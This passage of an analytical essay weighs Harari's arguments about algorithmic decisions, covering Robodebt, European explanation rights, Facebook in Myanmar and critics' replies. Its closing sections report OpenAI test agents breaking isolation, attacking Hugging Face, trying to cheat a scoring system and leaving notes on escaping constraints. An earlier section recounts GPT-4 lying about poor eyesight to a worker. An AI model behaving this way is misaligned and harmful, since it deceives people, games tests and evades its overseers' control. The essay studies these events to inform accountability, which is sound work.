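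Two lawsuits stopped the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But the case also led the department to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone. The government then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and accepted a court declaration that such debts had no proper basis.

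In May 2020 the government announced it would repay $746 million to about 381,000 people, and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

Robodebt's central calculation was division by 26, which is easy to understand, so unfathomability did not cause its failure. Harari's premise is not that understanding is enough to hold power to account, but Robodebt shows how much else has to go right. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that another misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people, and did not refer the two officials for prosecution because some of their key admissions were inadmissible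 in a criminal court.

Robodebt also gives Harari some support. A person who wanted to appeal needed to know what the department had done, but the royal commission found that this was "virtually impossible" to discover from the department's documents. A notice saying "we divided your yearly income by 26" would have shown many recipients the mistake at once. The people who eventually won did so because they understood the method and could explain why it did not prove they owed money.

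People challenging their debts might still have won if the department had estimated each fortnight's income with a neural network. The law would still have required actual earnings instead of an estimate, and payslips would still have shown which debts were false. Courts can often correct a system they don't understand when there is a right answer to compare its output with. But there is no equivalent of a payslip for checking a national budget or a prediction that someone will reoffend. Harari's third premise is most convincing for decisions like these, where critics have to attack the reasoning because they can't show that the result is wrong.

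### A right to an explanation

Harari proposes two remedies, a right to an explanation and institutions that vet algorithms. He doubts that the right alone would be enough, because even a truthful explanation of a model like the bank's might be of little use to the woman. He therefore wants institutions in which human experts and computers together examine algorithms too complicated for any individual and report their findings in terms the public can follow.

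European law partly provides the first remedy. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, by not giving her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The court that had to enforce the ruling then asked what the firm must tell her.

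The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the court's February 2025 answer. The firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as the auditor did for the refused borrower. If the firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

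A European Loomis would therefore have had a better chance of learning how the score worked, or at least of having a judge examine it. The words "actually applied" also partly address Rudin's worry that a legal explanation might not have to be accurate. They don't specify what a company should do if no one knows the principles. Such a company seemingly could not comply, which would give it a reason to choose a model that people can understand. The customer's experience is less encouraging, because she had already won in court and still had no explanation, and few people would go that far over €10 a month.

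Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and can cover a loan decision that an officer makes herself on the basis of a model's output. The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. A law aimed at unfathomable algorithms can easily miss simple ones that do as much harm. A European version of Robodebt, for example, would probably fall outside Article 86, because lawmakers did not intend the act to cover programs that merely carry out rules written by people.

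The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended much the same remedies as Harari. It said that where government automates decisions, it should explain the process in plain language, offer a clear path to review, and open its rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also said the government should consider having a body monitor and audit these systems. According to the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*, the government agreed to all the recommendations, at least in principle.

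But the Ombudsman had already examined Robodebt's rules in 2017 and approved them. An institution that vets algorithms needs the power to obtain documents, and its staff need to be willing to publish conclusions that ministers dislike. Some of the commission's less technical recommendations address these needs more directly. They would give public servants a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, require cabinet proposals to include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law, and have the tribunal publish significant rulings. Harari's combination of people and computers would add expertise, but the Ombudsman needed honest answers more.

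Explanations might also help with Harari's other worry, that people who can't understand the state stop trusting it and turn to populists. The experimental evidence is mixed. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), asked participants to imagine either a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm and whether the decision came with an explanation. Explanations increased trust more than access did, and some of the effect extended to trust in the human official, but the results differed between the two situations. In another experiment published that year, Bjorn Kleizen and colleagues found that telling people about a government's safeguards for ethical AI did little to increase their trust.

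Neither experiment measured whether people became better at spotting a bad decision. An explanation could make them more trusting and less inclined to appeal, which would be bad if the explanation were false. Robodebt's defenders offered much reassurance of this kind, and for more than two years they could cite the Ombudsman in support.

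## Who is deciding, algorithms or people? Harari's interviews and his reviewers' replies

People ran Robodebt, but Harari's first premise is that consequential decisions are now passing from people to algorithms. He puts this more strongly in interviews, where he insists that AI is an agent that makes decisions itself rather than a tool that a person directs.

Harari warns both that people won't understand the decisions and that they won't be able to control whatever makes them. Either problem can occur without the other. A bank's credit model can baffle everyone who works with it but do nothing until an employee runs it, while an AI agent can do something its owner forbade even if it writes out its reasoning in plain English. Audits and explanations help with the first problem, but the second requires secure test environments, constant monitoring and a way to switch the system off.

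### From tools to agents

In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay on chatbots that The Economist published in April 2023, Harari warns about manipulation and relies on neither of those two warnings. He argues that AI has mastered language, so it can mass-produce political content, write scriptures for new cults and befriend voters to change their minds. He already calls AI an "alien intelligence" and notes that it can create new ideas, which the printing press and radio never did. But he also writes of "AI tools" throughout and thinks governments can still regulate them. He proposes safety checks like those for new drugs and a rule that an AI must disclose that it is an AI.

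The following month he debated Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, for the French magazine Le Point. In Grallet and Pons (2023), *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*, LeCun compares AI to a knife, which people can use to cook or to kill. Harari answers that a knife can't decide which, whereas AI is "the first tool that potentially can replace us in decision making". He already makes his full argument from agency here, though he still calls AI a tool. In a conversation with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, reported in March 2024 in GZERO Media's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024), he instead calls AI the first technology that can "take power away from us".

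Harari returns to manipulation in *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?* (Harari, 2024), a New York Times essay adapted from *Nexus* and published that September. He describes a test in which researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to get past a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 asked a worker on a hiring site for help and, when the worker asked whether it was a robot, claimed to have poor eyesight. Harari takes this as evidence that AI can manipulate people to reach a goal, so AI's agency is secondary to manipulation in his argument. The episode has little to do with algorithms being unfathomable, since GPT-4 had told the experimenters that it should make up an excuse.

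Harari made agency his main argument in his interview with Nathan Gardels for Noema the same year. "It's not a tool," he said of AI. "It's an agent." He told Gardels to worry about "the AI bureaucrats, not the Terminators", and compared AI to a tax lawyer. The best tax lawyer in America, he explained, is weaker than any lion when alone on the savannah, but stronger than all the lions in the world inside the American legal system, because she knows how to use that system. A program that can do only one thing could likewise become powerful if a bank or an army put it in the right position. This version of the agency argument is the closest to *Nexus*, because it concerns ordinary administrative decisions.

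Harari gave both warnings in December 2024, in an interview with Bruce Edwards for F&D, the International Monetary Fund's magazine. He said that AIs might invent financial devices that "no human being is capable of understanding, let alone regulating", and that it was dangerous to release billions of "alien agents" without a way to control them. By "alien" he means that AI makes decisions and invents ideas in a fundamentally different way from people. The word fits both warnings, since something that thinks so differently could be hard to understand and hard to control.

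In 2026 Harari has based his argument mostly on AI's agency. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) reports that he did so at Davos in January. In July he told El País that a tool is something its user fully controls. He returned to his example of a knife, which can't decide whether to murder someone or cut salad, and said that an armed drone with AI could decide which building to hit. Jiménez Barca's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026) also reports that he cited AlphaGo's 2016 victory because the program won by inventing a new way to play. In *Nexus*, he had used AlphaGo to illustrate a decision that its makers couldn't explain.

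Harari's financial example has changed in the same way. In the book, he worried that nobody would understand finance any more. In August 2026, he told The Economist that AIs would take control of the financial system, according to the summary in El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026).

On 5 October he appeared in London with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports that his argument was entirely about humans losing control of AI. "Right now, we are still in control," he said, but he argued that no less intelligent being has ever controlled a more intelligent one, and gave the example that chickens don't control humans. He wanted companies to use existing AI systems in medicine and transport instead of racing to build a superintelligence.

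Harari's emphasis has changed over time, but he did not simply move from incomprehension to agency. He began with manipulation, and he was already talking about control in 2023, when he told LeCun "for now, we are still in control." Incomprehension is prominent in *Nexus* and when he addresses financial audiences, as at the Bank for International Settlements and in F&D. Elsewhere it has usually been a minor theme.

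The move to agency also makes the argument less specific to democracy. In *Nexus*, unfathomable decisions are deadly to a democracy but useful to a dictator, whereas an uncontrollable agent threatens both. Harari told Gardels that no Roman emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution, while ambitious subordinates overthrew or killed dozens of them, and that a dictator who adopts AI is taking on just such a subordinate. In London he said that fascism was not the worst case, because "fascism is still human". This may well be the more important warning, but it no longer depends on what elections and courts need in order to work, which was the original point of the argument from incomprehension.

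### When a person signs off

Harari is most careful about who is deciding when he discusses the war in Gaza. When Gardels asked him about Israel's use of AI to find targets, Harari said everyone he had spoken to agreed that AI had greatly sped up the choice of targets and that humans did the shooting, but they disagreed about who was really giving the orders. Some told him analysts approved the AI's suggestions with little checking, because they lacked the time or perhaps the will. Others said the AI drew attention to a building, and analysts then examined the evidence thoroughly before anyone bombed it. Harari didn't know whom to believe, and thought the practice had probably varied during the war.

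In both accounts a person approves the strike, so human approval alone does not settle whether an algorithm is making the decision. Judge Horne, for example, said that he would have given Eric Loomis the same sentence without the COMPAS score. To test such a statement, we would need to know how long the people in charge spend on each case, what else they look at, and how often they overrule the machine. If loan officers spend five seconds on each recommendation and reject one in ten thousand, the bank has delegated the decision to the algorithm, even if its rules require the officers to decide.

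Harari doesn't give figures like these for the banks, employers and universities on his list. His first premise is plausible and his examples are familiar, but he has mostly illustrated the premise rather than shown how much authority has moved from people to algorithms.

### Facebook and Myanmar

Harari's main example of a machine decision that has already done great harm is Facebook's role in the massacres of Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar. Facebook's algorithms promoted hateful posts about the Rohingya, and he treats this as a turning point in history because a non-human intelligence had contributed to mass killing. In his Spectator review, *Is now the most exciting point in human history?* (2024), the journalist James Ball objects that experts generally think Facebook mattered less than Harari suggests. He also points out that Facebook was unwilling to change its recommendation system or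 hire enough moderators for countries like Myanmar, and that these "are human decisions".

Harari's best reply is in the Noema interview. He says Facebook's managers set the algorithm to increase engagement, meaning the time and attention that users gave the site. Nobody programmed it to spread hatred, he argues, but it discovered that doing so increased engagement.

Both are right, because they are describing different decisions. The algorithm selected the posts, far too many for any manager to review, and it found a strategy that its makers hadn't intended. People chose the goal and left the system running. Ball's objection undermines any suggestion that responsibility passes to algorithms along with decisions, but it does not refute the premise that decisions are passing to them.

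LeCun unintentionally supports Ball's argument. He told Harari that the complaint about engagement would have been accurate around 2015, but that Facebook had since measured the bad effects and completely redesigned its ranking. If engineers could do that, the algorithm was never beyond human control, and the company could have acted sooner. LeCun did not date the redesign, and the worst of the violence in Myanmar came in 2017. Harari replied that correcting an error does not always undo its effects. He believes that the algorithms helped elect Donald Trump in 2016, and changing them afterwards could not reverse that result.

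LeCun also thought that machines already made most decisions. This didn't alarm him, because his examples were ordering search results and translating messages, and he thought users ultimately determined what the algorithms did. That is a reasonable view of a search engine, which people can stop using if it serves them badly, but the borrower in Harari's loan example has no such influence over the bank's model.

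### Alarm and countermeasures

*The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes a broader complaint. It accuses Harari of picking out bad news and extrapolating from it as though checks and countermeasures never appear. It also accuses him of biasing his argument by making AI almost godlike and people easy to fool. The reviewer argues that some people's belief in QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, does not show that almost everyone will soon believe whatever an AI invents.

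The point about extrapolation is fair for some of Harari's scenarios, especially the financial ones, but he does discuss countermeasures. Duncan's New York Times review, *Yuval Noah Harari's 'Nexus' explores AI risks and offers policy solutions*, cites Harari's example of email spam, which once wasted millions of hours a day. By 2015, Google said Gmail blocked 99.9 percent of it. Harari concluded that when technology giants are determined to build better algorithms, "they can usually do it". He also wants a ban on bots that pose as people, and institutions to vet algorithms. Reason's reviewer knows about some of these proposals but calls them "strangely muted".

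Harari makes this reply harder for himself when he argues from agency. He told Gardels that anyone who hopes to manage AI with built-in safety mechanisms and regulations "completely misunderstands" what an agent is. If that were true, his own proposals would not accomplish much either. He needs only the more moderate claim that such measures will sometimes fail because nobody can foresee everything an agent will do, which is much easier to defend.

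The historian Daniel Immerwahr has the opposite worry, that Harari doesn't do enough about the dangers he describes. His review in The Atlantic, *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* (2024), compares Harari to Silicon Valley's ideal chatbot, which raids libraries and reduces all of history to bullet points. According to an abstract of the print version, *A Brief History of Yuval Noah Harari* (2024), Immerwahr criticises him for neither offering specific solutions nor actively opposing AI development. Harari could answer that he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in building models more powerful than GPT-4, and that a ban on fake humans is quite specific. But he is much vaguer about the institutions that would examine unfathomable algorithms, and Immerwahr's criticism seems right on that point.

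Other critics mostly attack the history or the tone. In *The Doom Nexus* (2025), the historian Niall Ferguson calls Harari a prophet of doom whose alarm about AI rests on "shallow scholarship". The Week quotes Michael Marshall of New Scientist, who found some passages incisive and others banal, and thought the fears about AI added nothing new. Bad history would weaken Harari's account of how democracies correct themselves, but it would not show whether a bank's loan officers still make its decisions.

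The book has admirers too. The Economist called it "strikingly original", and its publisher quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, calling it "masterful and provocative". Duncan thinks the historical half is too vague to make a useful theory of information, but calls the half on AI a "useful, well-informed primer". He is also one of the few reviewers to single out the claim about unfathomable decisions. His list of AI's threats includes handing legal, financial and military judgement to systems too complex for people to understand.

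Few AI researchers have answered Harari by name, and those who have mostly discussed other dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, spoke with him at an event in Montreal in May 2023, with Harari joining remotely. They shared concerns, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI*. Suleyman debated him the same year on whether AI can be controlled and whether it has agency, according to the listing for Minton-Beddoes (2023), *What Does the AI Revolution Mean for Our Future?*

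LeCun came closest to Harari's claim that people cannot understand the algorithms. He did not think ChatGPT was dangerous yet, but said it might become so because it was closed, so researchers could not study it and people could not understand it. He proposed publishing such models. That would end the secrecy, but people still would not understand the models, as with the prison service's neural network.

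### The break-in at Hugging Face

Reason's reviewer had dismissed a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips exterminates humanity, arguing in part that nobody gives a product a single goal and releases it untested. But the trouble in July 2026 started during a test.

OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days and the agents gained access to five customer datasets. During the same week, Harari warned in his El País interview that AI can make its own decisions.

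OpenAI let three outside investigators examine what had happened. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at the company for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Hugging Face had suspected that it was stealing the answers. Greenblatt's summary adds that the agents spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept solutions they had got by cheating.

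This is strong evidence for machine agency in Harari's sense. OpenAI gave the agents a test, but no person told them to attack another company. They chose the target themselves and coordinated their work. *Brief independent investigation* also quotes one agent that judged another's conduct malicious and decided not to take part. This is hard to describe as people using a tool. It also resembles Harari's account of Facebook. In both cases, people set a measurable goal and the software pursued it in a way they hadn't wanted.

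But the agents were not particularly unfathomable. The investigators could study the agents' messages to one another and their written reasoning, and formed a view of their aims within days. The written reasoning may have been incomplete, but the investigators learned much more from it than the woman refused a loan could learn from anyone. People at OpenAI failed to stop the agents in time. That was a failure of control, and better monitoring might have prevented it even without a better understanding of the models.

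The incident is also less relevant to Harari's first premise than it seems. That premise concerns decisions that institutions hand over to algorithms, such as those on loans, grades and prison sentences, and nobody had given these agents any authority over Hugging Face. Harari told Gardels that people could shut down an unauthorised agent, and that the real danger lay in countless AI bureaucrats built into hospitals, schools and armies, which no country could switch off all at once.

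### Suing the company

Public officials have blamed OpenAI rather than its agents. In a letter demanding OpenAI's records, attorneys general from 15 states pointed out that the company had run the test without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, OpenAI had never confirmed that its isolated test environment was sealed. The attorneys general also cited a Reuters report that the agent had left notes for future versions on how to free themselves from the company's constraints. They evidently saw no conflict between treating this seriously as the agent's action and holding OpenAI responsible for it.

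California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about safety. He is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to end the practices. OpenAI says it is isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The court has not yet ruled.

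The law has long dealt with agents that make their own decisions. An employer, for example, can be liable for harm an employee causes at work, even if the employer never ordered it. Harari's distinction between tools and agents matters for predicting what AI will do, but it doesn't settle who should answer for it. Ball's argument about Facebook applies here almost unchanged, because people at OpenAI chose the goal, removed the safeguards and decided how closely to watch the AI.

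Secrecy has been the main obstacle to accountability so far. California says that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", redacted messages and a little information that was already public. The outside investigators also depended on OpenAI for access, and the company could redact their report, although they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. One reader responded that companies should have to give investigators the kind of access after serious incidents that American authorities have after a plane crash.
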